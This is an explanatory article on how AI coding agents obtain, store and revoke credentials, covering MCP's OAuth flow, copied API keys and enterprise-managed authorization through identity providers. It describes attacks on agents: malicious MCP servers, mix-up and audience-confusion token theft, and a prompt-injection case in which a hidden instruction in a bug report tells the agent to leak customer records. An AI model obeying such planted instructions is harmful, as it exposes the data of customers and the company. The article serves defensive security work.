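# How AI agents' credentials are stored, exposed and revoked under OAuth consent and under developer control

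## What credentials an AI agent holds and who can control them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and ordinary software carries it out. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists an agent's usual parts as one or more models that plan the work, a memory of earlier steps, and tools, which are functions the agent calls to read from the outside world or change it. A tool might search files, send email or query a database. Much of what an agent reads or changes is in other systems, which normally reject requests without proof of who is asking. The agent supplies that proof with a credential.

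*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats an agent that calls outside services as a client application, subject to the same rules of authentication (establishing who is asking) and authorization (deciding what they may do) as any web or phone app. But an agent is less predictable than a conventional app. When a user presses a button in a conventional app, it sends requests that its programmers wrote in advance. An agent may start from a forwarded email thread and a vague instruction and work out the requests itself, so whoever gives it a credential can't list beforehand everything the agent will do with it.

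Suppose a customer reports that invoices show the wrong total, and a developer asks the coding agent on a laptop to find the cause. The agent has to read the bug report in the company's issue tracker, where teams log faults and planned work, and then query the production database, which holds live customer data. To do either, it needs its language model, which usually runs on a vendor's servers. The agent therefore needs three credentials, one each for the model, the tracker and the database.

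The model credential is the easiest to overlook. Anthropic's *Authentication* explains that a developer using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can log in through a browser or supply a key in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a process. OpenAI's *Authentication* describes a similar choice between a ChatGPT login and a key for its agent, Codex. A thief who takes a model credential can run the model at someone else's expense. If the credential is a full login to Anthropic's claude.ai, the thief can also reach the user's connectors, which are links to outside services. A one-year token that Anthropic offers for scripts can only make model requests. The tracker and database credentials matter instead because they give access to the company's own data.

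### The vocabulary

A secret is any value that grants access to whoever presents it. Passwords are secrets, and so are most of the keys and tokens that agents use. Many of these secrets are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession can use in every way that any other possessor can, without proving that it holds a cryptographic key. If someone copies the tracker token from the developer's laptop, the tracker cannot tell the copy from the original by the token alone.

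An API key is a fixed string that a service issues to a program, and it usually stays valid until someone cancels it. A personal access token lets software act with the rights of the user who created it. A person normally creates either credential on the service's settings page, copies it and pastes it somewhere the agent can read.

OAuth was created because people were giving third-party programs their passwords, which is worse than pasting keys. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard's core document, describes the problems with this. The program had to store the password, typically in clear text, and got far more access than it needed. The user could cut it off only by changing the password, which also cut off every other program that used it. In Hardt's example of OAuth, a printing service needs a user's photos from a photo-sharing site. The user logs in to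 a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request there, a step called OAuth consent. That server then issues the printing service its own credential.

The client then receives an access token, which it sends with each request and which usually lasts for minutes or hours. It may also receive a longer-lived refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again. The client sends the refresh token only to the server that issues tokens, never to the service that holds the data. In Jones and Hardt's sample reply, the access token expires after 3,600 seconds and comes with a refresh token.

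A token can carry scopes, which are named permissions such as reading files. Each issuing server defines its own scopes, so a company that wants to limit its agents to "read" access has to check what "read" covers on each service.

By default, OAuth tokens are often limited and temporary, while API keys are often broad and permanent. But SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* points out that a service can also give an ordinary API token narrow permissions and an expiry date, and let its owner revoke it separately from other tokens. A thief can replay either kind. OAuth adds a standard way to request and renew access.

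An identity provider is the system, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra, through which a company's staff sign in. A non-human identity is an account, key or token that software uses, rather than one a person signs in with. Agents don't fit neatly into this distinction because, as CrowdStrike's *The Identity Problem Hiding in AI Agent Deployments* explains, a server may issue an OAuth token in the user's name or in the agent's own. If the tracker token names the developer, it can also name the type of agent, but it has no standard field for the particular agent session. If the token names the agent, the common token format has no standard field for the developer the agent is working for.

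### How the agent reaches the tracker and the database

Many agents now connect to services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of its software kits at more than 400 million a month, four times the figure at the start of the year. (Downloads count automated builds as well as people, so they are a loose guide to use.)

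In the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the AI application is the host, and it creates one client for each server it connects to. A server is any program that offers tools or data in the protocol's format, wherever it runs. A local server runs as a process on the user's own machine. It exchanges messages with the agent through standard input and output, the plain text channels between programs, and typically serves a single client. A remote server communicates over HTTP, usually runs on the infrastructure of the company whose service it exposes, and typically serves many clients. The developer in the example might well use a remote server run by the tracker's maker and a small local server that passes queries to the database.

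That difference in location largely determines how each server gets its credentials. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), authorization is optional, but a server that supports it over HTTP should follow the protocol's OAuth rules. A local server that uses standard input and output should instead take its credentials from the environment. A developer who follows the specification would therefore approve the tracker on a consent screen and put the database password in an environment variable, without necessarily making a judgment about security. Practice is looser than these recommendations, since the HTTP transport also supports API keys and custom headers.

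A remote server that connects an agent to another platform needs its own credential for that platform, which the developer may never see. The server can't forward the agent's token, because the specification forbids servers to accept or pass on tokens meant for anyone else. South notes that MCP had not fully standardised this second login and that it often relied on custom code. An administrator who has approved the agent's access to the server may therefore not know what credentials the server itself holds.

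### How a credential is issued and where it is kept

Agent credentials differ in how the agent got them and where they are stored between uses. Someone either consented to a request or copied a key, and the credential is stored either on the developer's machine or in a hosted service. All four combinations exist, although people often discuss only two. In one, employees approve applications through OAuth and the company governs the approvals. In the other, developers paste keys into files on their laptops without company oversight.

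| | On the developer's machine | In a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| **Consent** | The tracker's OAuth token, which the coding agent saves in a file on the laptop | An OpenAI login that a cloud agent draws from a hosted secret store |
| **Copied key** | The database password, which the developer puts in an environment variable | A package-registry token that an organisation's owner enters once and a cloud agent receives as an environment variable |

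SecretSpec connected Claude Code to several remote MCP servers on Linux and found the access tokens in plaintext in the agent's credentials file, protected only by file permissions. SecretSpec has a stake in this finding because it proposes its own secret-storage tool as the remedy, but Anthropic documents the same file and permissions for Linux. On macOS, Claude Code normally uses the system's encrypted Keychain. The token is easy to miss because the developer clicks "approve" in the browser and returns to a working connection without copying anything, but the agent still has to store the token if the connection is to survive a restart. SecretSpec seems right that OAuth governs how a client obtains and renews a credential, but not where the client stores it.

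In the bottom-right cell, an environment variable has a central owner. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on tasks in a temporary environment that GitHub runs. According to GitHub's *Configure secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent*, an organisation's owner can enter a secret once and choose which repositories may use it, and the agent receives it as an environment variable. Secrets whose names begin with a special prefix go only to MCP servers. Until 8 May 2026, administrators had to set such secrets one repository at a time (GitHub, *More flexible secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). Somebody still has to copy the key, but individual developers need not keep it on their laptops. Central control is incomplete, because a secret set on a single repository overrides an organisation-wide one of the same name.

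A service that hosts a credential does not necessarily protect it. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* tells users not to put credentials in the environment variables of Claude Code's cloud sessions, because anyone who uses the environment can read them and the service has no dedicated secrets store. The service does protect the user's real GitHub token by keeping it outside the session's virtual machine, in a proxy that swaps it in for a limited substitute. Kiro's *Environment Variables* describes a coding agent that works in a hosted sandbox. Kiro encrypts stored secrets but exposes them to the agent as environment variables while a task runs, so the encryption does not keep them from the agent.

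A hosted store can also hold both API keys and OAuth credentials. Docker has users put a cloud agent's credentials in a cloud secret store before they launch the agent. Claude Code uses an API key, while Codex can use either an API key or an OAuth credential.

The distinction between consent and copying is not always clear. A developer who wants the one-year token that Anthropic offers for scripts first approves access in the browser. The command that creates the token then prints it in the terminal without saving it, and the developer copies it into an environment variable. From then on, people handle it much like an API key. One option for signing in to Anthropic's developer console also takes the user through the browser, but it leaves a newly created API key on the machine. An administrator who knows only that staff log in through the browser therefore can't tell which kind of credential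 is on their laptops.

### Who can control what

A company can have two kinds of control over an agent's credentials, and it can have either one without the other. Control over issue means deciding which agents may access which services, and with which scopes. Control over storage means deciding who can read, replace or delete the copy of a credential that the agent uses.

A company can use an identity provider to control the issue of credentials. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a stable extension, enterprise-managed authorization, that lets a company set which MCP servers its employees may reach through its identity provider. Okta (2026) lists Atlassian and Linear, which make issue trackers, and Supabase, which hosts databases, among the participants in a beta programme with Anthropic. But a company could approve an issue tracker centrally and still have a live token on every developer's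 laptop. It could also move a database password into a hosted store without knowing who created the password or who else had kept a copy.

To compare the arrangements properly, it helps to follow a credential through five stages:

- **Issue.** Someone approves a request or creates a key, and so fixes what it can reach and for how long. For the tracker this might be the developer at a consent screen, or an administrator beforehand. For the database it is whoever set up the account and gave the developer its password.
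- **Storage.** The credential waits between uses in a file, a system keychain or a hosted store. Other programs on the same machine may or may not be able to read it.
- **Use.** The agent, or a server working for it, presents the credential. What matters here is whether the agent itself ever handles the reusable value, and whose name the service records.
- **Rotation.** Someone or something replaces the credential with a new one. With a refresh token the client can get new access tokens by itself. With a copied password, a person or a script has to change it at the database and then update every place that uses it.
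- **Revocation.** Someone makes the credential stop working, and this has to happen at the service that accepts it. A developer who deletes the database password from the laptop has tidied the laptop, but the database will go on accepting that password from anyone else who has it.

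## How OAuth consent gives an agent a token

In the running example, the coding agent has to read a bug report, and it reaches the issue tracker through a remote MCP server. Suppose the agent has never connected to that server, so it has no token for it and no record of who issues them. The MCP specification of 28 July 2026 sets out how the agent obtains an access token.

Four parties take part. The developer owns the tracker account. The coding agent contains the MCP client, which asks for the token. The authorization server logs the developer in, asks for approval and issues the token. The tracker's MCP server accepts the token. The tracker's maker may run both servers, or another company may run the authorization server.

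### From a refusal to the authorization server

The agent starts by sending the MCP server an ordinary request with no token. The server refuses it with HTTP status code 401, which means that the request needs authorization. With names filled in for the tracker, the Model Context Protocol's sample reply looks like this:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.tracker.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
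  scope="issues:read"
```

The long address leads to a short document in which the MCP server lists the authorization servers whose tokens it accepts. If the reply leaves the address out, the client looks for the document at standard paths on the MCP server. The client then picks an authorization server from the list and downloads from that server a second document with the addresses for logging in and collecting tokens. Because the client finds these addresses automatically, a developer can connect an agent to a new service by pasting in one URL.

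This convenience carries a risk, because the agent follows directions from a server that the developer may know little about. A malicious MCP server can list any authorization server. Several checks later in the flow address this, and one applies at this stage. Each authorization server has a URL, called its issuer, that identifies it. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the issuer in the downloaded document to be identical to the one the client used to find the document. If a document on attacker.example gives its issuer as honest.example, the client must reject it.

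### Registering the client

Before an authorization server can show a useful consent screen, it needs the client's name and a redirect address for sending the browser back afterwards. In ordinary OAuth, a programmer registers the app in advance and receives a client ID. But MCP users connect any client to any server, and no vendor can register its client with every authorization server.

The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) therefore gives an order of preference. A client uses pre-registered details if it has them. Otherwise, it should use a Client ID Metadata Document if the authorization server supports the method. The client ID is then the web address of a small file that the client's maker publishes. For the coding agent, the file would hold the agent's name and a redirect address on the developer's laptop. The authorization server downloads the file, checks that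 the client ID inside matches the file's address exactly, and refuses any redirect address that the file does not list. This prevents an attacker who copies the agent's client ID from having the developer's browser deliver the result to the attacker's website.

The fallback is an older method, Dynamic Client Registration, in which the client posts its details to the authorization server and gets back a new client ID. In a post on client registration, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers say they wanted to move away from this method partly because each installation registers separately. The same application on a Windows machine and on a Mac counts as two clients, and an administrator may find thousands of entries for one program. The registration address also accepts entries from anyone without a login, which exposes the server's database to denial-of-service attacks. With a metadata document,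 an administrator can allow or block the whole application by a single identifier.

The July 2026 version deprecated Dynamic Client Registration. It still works with authorization servers that don't support the newer method, metadata documents, but a future version will remove it, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The Model Context Protocol's tutorial for people who build servers, *Understanding Authorization in MCP*, still teaches pre-registration and the deprecated method and leaves out metadata documents.

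Pre-registration and Dynamic Client Registration can both give a client an ID, and sometimes a client secret, that belongs to one authorization server. The tracker's MCP server may later list a different authorization server, perhaps because its maker changed login providers or because someone tampered with the server. Since July 2026, the client has had to store these credentials under the issuer that supplied them, and it may not present them to any other. Without that rule, a hostile authorization server could collect a client secret by getting itself listed. Metadata-document IDs don't need this protection because they are public addresses that any authorization server can look up.

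None of this proves that the program asking for access is the coding agent. The agent receives its redirect at a localhost address, which is on the laptop itself. A malicious program on the same laptop can present the agent's genuine client ID and listen at the same address, and the consent screen will show the agent's real name. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says that metadata documents alone can't prevent this. It requires authorization servers to display the redirect address's hostname, and recommends an extra warning for clients that redirect only to localhost. This is probably not the easiest way for an attacker to get access, because the developer must already have run the malicious program, which may then be able to read the agent's saved tokens directly.

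### What the developer approves

Before it opens the browser, the client makes up a long random string, the code verifier, and computes a SHA-256 hash of it, the code challenge. It keeps the verifier and sends only the challenge. This is the first half of a safeguard called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The agent then opens the developer's browser at an address like the following, shown here with line breaks and without the usual character encoding:

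```
https://auth.tracker.example/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=https://agent.example/oauth/client.json
  &redirect_uri=http://localhost:3000/callback
  &scope=issues:read
  &resource=https://mcp.tracker.example/mcp
  &code_challenge=q7Xw2...
  &code_challenge_method=S256
  &state=k81fz...
```

The developer logs in on the authorization server's own page, so the agent never handles the password. The consent screen shows the client's name and the access it is requesting. If the developer approves, the authorization server redirects the browser to the agent's local address with an authorization code, a string the agent can exchange for a token. The redirect also includes the random `state` value from the request. The client should discard any response where that value is missing or wrong, since it may come from a login the developer never started.

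The scopes determine how much the developer has approved. A client requests the scope given in the 401 reply, here `issues:read`. If the reply gave none, the client requests every scope listed in the MCP server's metadata. Under the specification, that list is meant to be the minimum for basic use, but the server's operator writes it and nothing in the flow enforces that limit. The tutorial's demonstration server has one scope, `mcp:tools`, which covers all its tools. A tracker built the same way would show the developer a single line covering both reading and deleting issues.

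### Exchanging the code for a token

The agent now sends the code directly to the authorization server, along with the code verifier it kept. The authorization server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge from the earlier request. Someone who intercepted the code on its way through the browser can't redeem it without the verifier. PKCE matters most for public clients, which can't keep a permanent secret, and a program on a developer's laptop normally counts as one. If the authorization server's metadata does not list support for PKCE, the client must refuse to continue.

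PKCE does not help when the agent sends the code to the wrong server. A coding agent may deal with dozens of authorization servers, and an attacker may run one of them. In a mix-up attack, the developer connects the agent to an MCP server that lists the attacker's authorization server. When the browser arrives there, the attacker redirects it to the tracker's real authorization server, copying in the agent's client ID and code challenge. The developer sees the real login page and the agent's real name, and approves. The agent receives a genuine code, but because it began this login with the attacker's server, it sends the code and the verifier there. The attacker can then redeem both at the tracker's authorization server.

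The July 2026 version added a check against this attack. An authorization server should put its own issuer into the redirect, in a parameter called `iss`. The client compares it, character for character, with the issuer it recorded before opening the browser. In the attack the two differ, so the client must not send the code anywhere. This comparison depends on the earlier check on the metadata document. Without that check, the attacker's document could carry the tracker's issuer, and the two values would match.

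In their May 2026 release-candidate post, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers describe this as a defence that takes little effort against a kind of attack more common where one client deals with many servers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The defence is incomplete for now because the specification says only that authorization servers *should* send `iss`, and the client carries on if a server neither sends nor advertises it. Accounts at an authorization server that hasn't adopted the parameter therefore stay exposed, however careful the client is. The maintainers expect a future version to make `iss` compulsory.

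If the request is valid, the authorization server replies with an access token and its lifetime. The tutorial's sample reply gives a lifetime of 3,600 seconds, but the decoded token it shows from a test server lasted only 60. The reply may also contain a refresh token.

Until July 2026 the specification gave little guidance on how a client should request a refresh token. Arcade, which sells a platform for agent tools, found that some MCP clients never requested one, so their users had to log in again whenever the access token expired. Under a section since added to the specification, a client that wants a refresh token should list `refresh_token` among the grant types in its metadata, and it may request the `offline_access` scope if the authorization server offers it. The server can still choose not to issue a refresh token. For public clients, it must also rotate refresh tokens, replacing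 the old one when the client uses it.

A refresh token can allow wider access than the access token issued with it. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token Scope* (Parecki, 2026), an early draft for the Internet's main standards body, proposes a field that would disclose the refresh token's scope when it differs from the access token's, so that a client can get wider access later without a new consent screen. Anyone who judges an agent's access by its current access token may therefore underestimate it.

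### Using the token and asking for more

The agent repeats its original request, this time with the token attached:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.tracker.example
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_issue
```

The client must send the token in this header with every request, and never in the URL. On each request, the MCP server checks that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this MCP server. A token's intended recipient is called its audience. The audience comes from the `resource` parameter in the sample authorization request, and the client must repeat that parameter when it redeems the code.

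The audience check stops a malicious MCP server from using the developer's token to access another service. A server might offer free diagram tools and list the tracker's real authorization server as its own. The developer approves what looks like a routine login, and the agent sends the resulting token to the diagram server, whose operator tries it on the tracker. The tracker might accept a token with no audience, but it has to reject one whose audience is the diagram server's address. The Model Context Protocol (2025) made the parameter compulsory for clients in June 2025 to prevent this kind of theft, according to its changelog. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) calls confusion over audience the most common exploit in production but gives no figures.

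The protection works only if the authorization server uses the parameter, which clients must send even to servers that ignore it. The tutorial configures its test server to put the same fixed audience on every token, whatever the client sent, and warns that a production system must derive the audience from the client's request. A company that runs its own MCP servers should test whether its authorization server does this, because the login looks the same to the developer either way.

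The agent finds the cause of the wrong invoice totals and tries to add a comment to the bug report, but its token only allows reading. The MCP server should reply with status code 403, the error `insufficient_scope` and the required scope, such as `issues:write`. The agent can then make a step-up request, which sends the developer back to the browser to approve a token with more scopes. It requests the new scope along with those it requested before, so that the new token can still read. The agent should give up if the request fails a few times.

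Step-up requests let a company start its agents with narrow access and widen it when a task requires more. But the procedure only adds scopes and has no step for removing a scope the agent no longer needs. By the end of a long job, a token may carry every permission the agent needed at any point.

The MCP server also cannot use a step-up request to make the developer sign in again. According to WorkOS, a vendor of login software, the specification covers missing permissions but has no standard way for a server to require a more recent login. The tutorial's decoded token records when the user signed in, about half an hour before the token was issued. A tracker could use such a field to detect an old login, but it would need a mechanism outside the protocol to make the developer log in again before the agent deleted a thousand issues.

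### What July 2026 added

Most of this flow is older than the July 2026 version. The November 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) already required PKCE and the audience check. In the table below, the dates for most of the other main parts come from the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* and earlier changelogs. The July entries on refresh tokens and on keeping earlier scopes come from the protocol's release-candidate post.

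| Version | Additions to the authorization flow |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | MCP servers point clients to a separate authorization server; clients must send the `resource` parameter |
| November 2025 | Client ID Metadata Documents as a recommended method; step-up requests for more scope |
| July 2026 | Issuer check on the redirect; client credentials bound to their issuer; guidance on refresh tokens; clients keep earlier scopes during a step-up; Dynamic Client Registration deprecated |

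The July version also requires clients that use Dynamic Client Registration to declare what kind of application they are. Without that declaration, some authorization servers treated every newly registered client as a website and rejected the localhost redirects that desktop agents use.

In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) reviews the release's six authorization refinements and concludes that none introduces a fundamentally new idea. That seems right and is mostly good news for a company that already runs OAuth, because its staff will know the concepts. A product that "supports MCP authorization" may still lack the issuer check if its makers built it to the November 2025 version, so a buyer should ask which version it follows.

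### What a valid token leaves unsettled

Every check described so far protects the token on its way to the right client and the right server. By default, it is an ordinary bearer token, so a copy stolen after the agent saves it works until it expires. The audience check doesn't stop a thief who uses the token at the server it was issued for. Short lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen access token but help less with a stolen refresh token, which can last longer. A stolen copy of a key-bound token would be useless without the key, and the protocol's maintainers plan to finalise a specification for such tokens.

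The specification requires clients to store tokens securely and to keep refresh tokens confidential in transit and at rest, but it does not specify whether to use a system keychain, an encrypted file or a hosted store. SecretSpec's plaintext file on Linux held tokens from this kind of login. An administrator has to check where each agent stores its tokens on each operating system.

Scopes have a different weakness, which matters more for agents than for conventional apps. They limit the kinds of action an agent may take, but they can't show whether a particular action is sensible. Suppose the bug report came from a customer's web form, and someone has hidden an instruction in it to paste customer records into a public comment. If the agent follows the instruction, its request passes the MCP server's checks because the token is valid, has the right audience and has a scope that covers comments.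 As Dissanayaka observes, OAuth captures the user's consent once, when the user grants access, and the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured. The article proposes a separate layer of software around the agent to compare each request for wider access with what the user meant.

The flow also needs a user present to give consent. If the developer schedules the agent to triage new bug reports at 2 a.m., a refresh token from the previous afternoon may maintain its access overnight, but the authorization server may not have issued one or may since have revoked it. If the agent gets a 403 response and needs another scope, nobody will be there to approve it. The specification mentions clients that act on their own behalf, without a user. In the step-up procedure, they may request more scope or abandon the request, but the main flow has no separate path for them.

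The Model Context Protocol's core maintainers acknowledged this problem in their August 2026 roadmap post, writing that authorization is "built around a person approving access in a browser". They said this works well for interactive clients, but more and more callers are agents that run as cloud workloads and act for a user who isn't present, or that hand narrower authority to sub-agents. The full roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026), last updated on 16 November, adds that existing MCP servers "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens". The consent flow's main gap is therefore that it needs a person present, which pushes unattended agents back towards the long-lived secrets that OAuth should make unnecessary.

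The maintainers want agents to be able to present their own identity or one a user has delegated to them. They intend to build on existing standards, including the one used for approval through a company's identity provider. In mid-November the working group for this was still forming. The maintainers have dropped their December 2026 target for the next version of the specification, which is now due on 30 March 2027. The roadmap gives no date for agent identity.

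## How a company can approve agent access through its identity provider

In the consent flow, the developer alone approves the agent's access to the tracker, although the bug reports belong to the company. If 200 developers connect their agents, they make 200 separate decisions, and the company may see none of them, even if everyone signs in to the tracker through Okta. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) explains that an ordinary OAuth connection runs directly between two applications, so it is not visible to the identity provider that signs people in to both.

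Under the standard model, the employee also chooses which account to connect, and the company cannot require a work account. A developer whose browser is logged in to a personal tracker account can approve the agent for that account, and the agent may then write company data there. The launch announcement for the Model Context Protocol's newer remedy, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026), lists this among the standard model's faults. Tabata and Obuchi (2026), in *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak*, add that people who face one approval screen after another start to approve without reading, but they give no measurements.

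### Restricting third-party applications

Google Workspace and Microsoft Entra gave companies partial control over this kind of access before agents arrived, by letting an administrator decide which outside applications may use staff accounts. In Google Workspace, the administrator can trust, limit or block an application, and can set a default for applications that nobody has reviewed. In Entra, the administrator can stop employees from consenting to applications themselves, or let them consent only to low-risk permissions for applications from verified publishers. Employees can request approval for anything else, and the administrator can approve an application once for the whole company.

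Approval through the identity provider works well when the agent needs company mail or files, because Google or Microsoft issues the tokens for that data. An AI application that the administrator has blocked can't get a token for an employee's Google Drive, even if the employee tries to approve it. But the administrator's approval, like an employee's own consent, covers every task that employees later give the application.

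These controls don't cover services that issue their own tokens. If the developers log in to the tracker with their Google accounts, the Google administrator can see that the tracker received their names and email addresses. But when the tracker's authorization server later gives the coding agent a token, Google isn't involved and can't block it. A consent setting also doesn't stop a developer from creating a personal access token on the tracker's settings page.

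Some services have their own application approval. In Slack, for example, an administrator must install the Claude app for the organisation before staff can connect to it. A company could use this kind of approval at every service that offers it, but it would then have to manage its policy separately in each service's console.

### From the employee's login to an access token

Enterprise-managed authorization lets the identity provider decide even when another company issues the token. Parecki (2025), in *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows*, proposed it, and the Model Context Protocol's maintainers declared it stable on 18 June 2026. Okta calls the general pattern Cross App Access. It relies on a signed statement called an ID-JAG, short for Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format for signed statements that another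 program can check.)

With Okta as the identity provider, the coding agent would get its tracker token like this:

1. The developer signs in to the agent through Okta. The agent receives an identity token, which is Okta's signed statement of who the developer is.
2. The agent sends the identity token back to Okta and requests an ID-JAG for the tracker, with the scopes it wants. Okta applies the administrator's policy, which may depend on the developer's group or role. It can grant the request, cut the scopes, refuse, or demand a stronger or more recent login first.
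3. The agent presents the ID-JAG to the tracker's authorization server and proves which client it is. The server checks the assertion, finds the developer's tracker account and issues an access token of its own.
4. The agent calls the tracker's MCP server with that access token, just as it would after ordinary consent.

The developer never sees a consent screen for the tracker. With names filled in from the running example, the contents of an ID-JAG look roughly like this:

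```json
{
  "iss": "https://company.idp.example",
  "sub": "U019488227",
  "email": "developer@company.example",
  "aud": "https://auth.tracker.example",
  "client_id": "https://agent.example/oauth/client.json",
  "resource": "https://mcp.tracker.example/mcp",
  "scope": "issues:read",
  "iat": 1311280970,
  "exp": 1311281270,
  "jti": "9e43f81b64a33f20116179"
}
```

The `iss` field names the identity provider, and `sub` is its identifier for the developer. The `aud` field names the only authorization server that may accept the assertion. The `client_id` must match the client that presents it. A thief who copies an ID-JAG would therefore also need to pass as that client and use the assertion before it expires. This one lasts five minutes, like the sample reply that Parecki and colleagues give.

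Okta never issues a tracker token. Atlassian has built the flow into its own MCP server. Its authorization server validates each assertion in one place and then issues an ordinary Atlassian token because, the company says, its products could not trust outside tokens directly. The server may narrow the scopes or refuse the user even after the identity provider has approved the request. A company can therefore use Okta to block access, but not to give an employee rights that Atlassian would withhold.

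| Step | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The identity provider, under the company's rules | Whether this is the employee, and how strong the proof must be |
| Request for an ID-JAG | The company's administrators, through policy at the identity provider | Whether this employee may use this client with this service, and with which scopes |
| Exchange for an access token | The service's authorization server | Whether to honour the assertion, which account it belongs to, what scopes to grant and for how long |
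| Tool call | The MCP server | Whether the token covers the request |

The tracker's authorization server should not issue a refresh token in this flow. When the access token expires, the agent normally gets a new one through Okta, which applies the current policy again. Someone who has left the company can keep access only until the last token expires.

### What has to be in place first

The flow depends on trust that administrators and software makers set up beforehand. Okta has to recognise the coding agent as an application that employees sign in to. The tracker's authorization server has to recognise the agent under the client ID that Okta writes into each assertion. Dynamic Client Registration creates a new ID for each installation, so it cannot be used for this flow, and Anthropic does not support it there. The tracker also has to accept the company's Okta account as an authority on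 who its users are. Finally, an administrator has to permit the agent to act for employees at the tracker with a given set of scopes.

Accepting that authority is the riskiest part for the tracker's maker, since whoever controls a trusted identity provider can vouch for any user. Under Anthropic's instructions, the authorization server should therefore tie each customer's workspace to a single issuer and compare the issuer's full address. It also should not match people by email address alone, because anyone who runs an identity provider can put any address in an assertion. The server should rely on an address only if it has verified that address or the workspace has verified the email domain.

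The client also has to prove its identity. Parecki and colleagues recommend the flow only for clients that can keep a secret, and ordinary consent for public clients, such as most agents on laptops. Setup instructions from Descope, another identity provider, put a client secret in the settings of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. The administrator can deliver the secret by company policy, or a developer can paste it into a local file. The secret works only with proof of an employee's login, which the client also has to store. A thief who copied both could probably request tokens for every service the employee may reach while the login remained valid.

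To connect Claude to Slack this way, a company needs an organisation owner in Slack, a top-level administrator in Okta and an owner in Claude. Anthropic has since added a shortcut in which an administrator approves one consent screen and Claude registers the issuer with the service, but each service has to build support for it.

### Who supports it

Okta was the only identity provider at launch. Anthropic supported the extension in Claude, Claude Code and its Cowork product, and Visual Studio Code had it in preview. Seven companies supported it in their MCP servers: Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase.

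Before this flow, a company using Supabase through Claude had to make people organisation owners or "hand out Personal Access Tokens to everyone on your team", Supabase's security chief, Bil Harmer, said in Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*. An owner has far more power than a person needs just to query data. With the new flow, the identity provider controls access by role and nobody has to copy a token. Harmer was speaking as a launch partner, but his account is more believable because it is unflattering to his own product's earlier options.

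WorkOS reports that Claude's version later became generally available and added Datadog, Notion and Slack, for a total of ten services, with Exa, Miro and Zoom to follow. Anthropic's help article still describes the feature as a beta and lists only the launch services, so administrators are better off checking for the "Auto-connect" label in Claude's connector directory. Slack limits the feature to its Enterprise+ plan.

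Five days after the launch, SiliconANGLE's *Okta expands Cross App Access ecosystem to secure AI agent connections* (2026) reported that more than 25 software makers had signed on to Cross App Access, including Cloudflare, Datadog, Docker and Zoom. These companies did not necessarily have working connections yet. Zoom was on the list in June, but WorkOS still showed it as "coming soon" for Claude after general availability. The most concrete usage figure comes from an engineer at an Anthropic customer, who describes 2,000 employees provisioned through Okta.

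On 24 August 2026, Okta announced that Agent SSO, which brings Cross App Access into its core sign-on product, was generally available. Administrators can register an agent in that product and connect it to applications that support the standard. In September, Okta replaced a manual questionnaire for application makers with a self-service submission.

Other identity providers are further behind. Tabata and Obuchi describe support in Keycloak, a widely used open-source identity provider, but in September 2026 that support was experimental and the project advised against using it in production. Microsoft is listed as an adopter because of Visual Studio Code, but a company using Microsoft Entra cannot necessarily use the flow everywhere. Atlassian's *Add Microsoft Entra ID Supportability for Enterprise Managed Authentication*, an open customer request, records that nobody has formally tested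 Entra with Atlassian's server.

To work around the shortage of identity providers, Anthropic now offers a beta feature in which Claude issues the signed assertion, so the company needs no identity provider. The assertion states that the user is a current member of the company's Claude organisation and gives an email address but no groups. Employees don't have to go through consent screens, but Anthropic is then vouching for the users of its own agent. A business that adopted the extension to get an independent check on its AI vendor should therefore choose assertions from its own identity provider.

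### Access outside the identity provider's control

According to the charter of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) interest group for the extension, the flow is useful only when the identity provider, the client and the server's authorization server all work together. The ID-JAG specification by Parecki and colleagues lets a client present an unexpired ID-JAG again to get another access token, but Anthropic tells authorization servers to accept each assertion only once. A client that reused assertions would therefore fail at a server that followed Anthropic's instructions. ID-JAG is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the main Internet standards body, although the MCP extension that uses it is stable.

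Employees may still be able to sign in individually to a connector that supports managed authorization. According to Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization*, an administrator can enable both managed authorization and browser sign-in. Claude then tries managed authorization first and, if that fails, prompts the employee to sign in individually. This lets employees keep working when Okta malfunctions, but the same prompt might also appear when Okta refuses access. An administrator who relies on those refusals should make managed authorization compulsory, which Claude allows, or at least test what happens after a refusal.

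That setting applies only in Claude. A developer could still connect a different agent to the same tracker through ordinary consent unless the tracker blocks this. The Model Context Protocol's reference page for the extension, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, says a server can require the managed flow, but extensions are never active by default. Employees can also add personal connectors in Claude alongside the ones the company provides.

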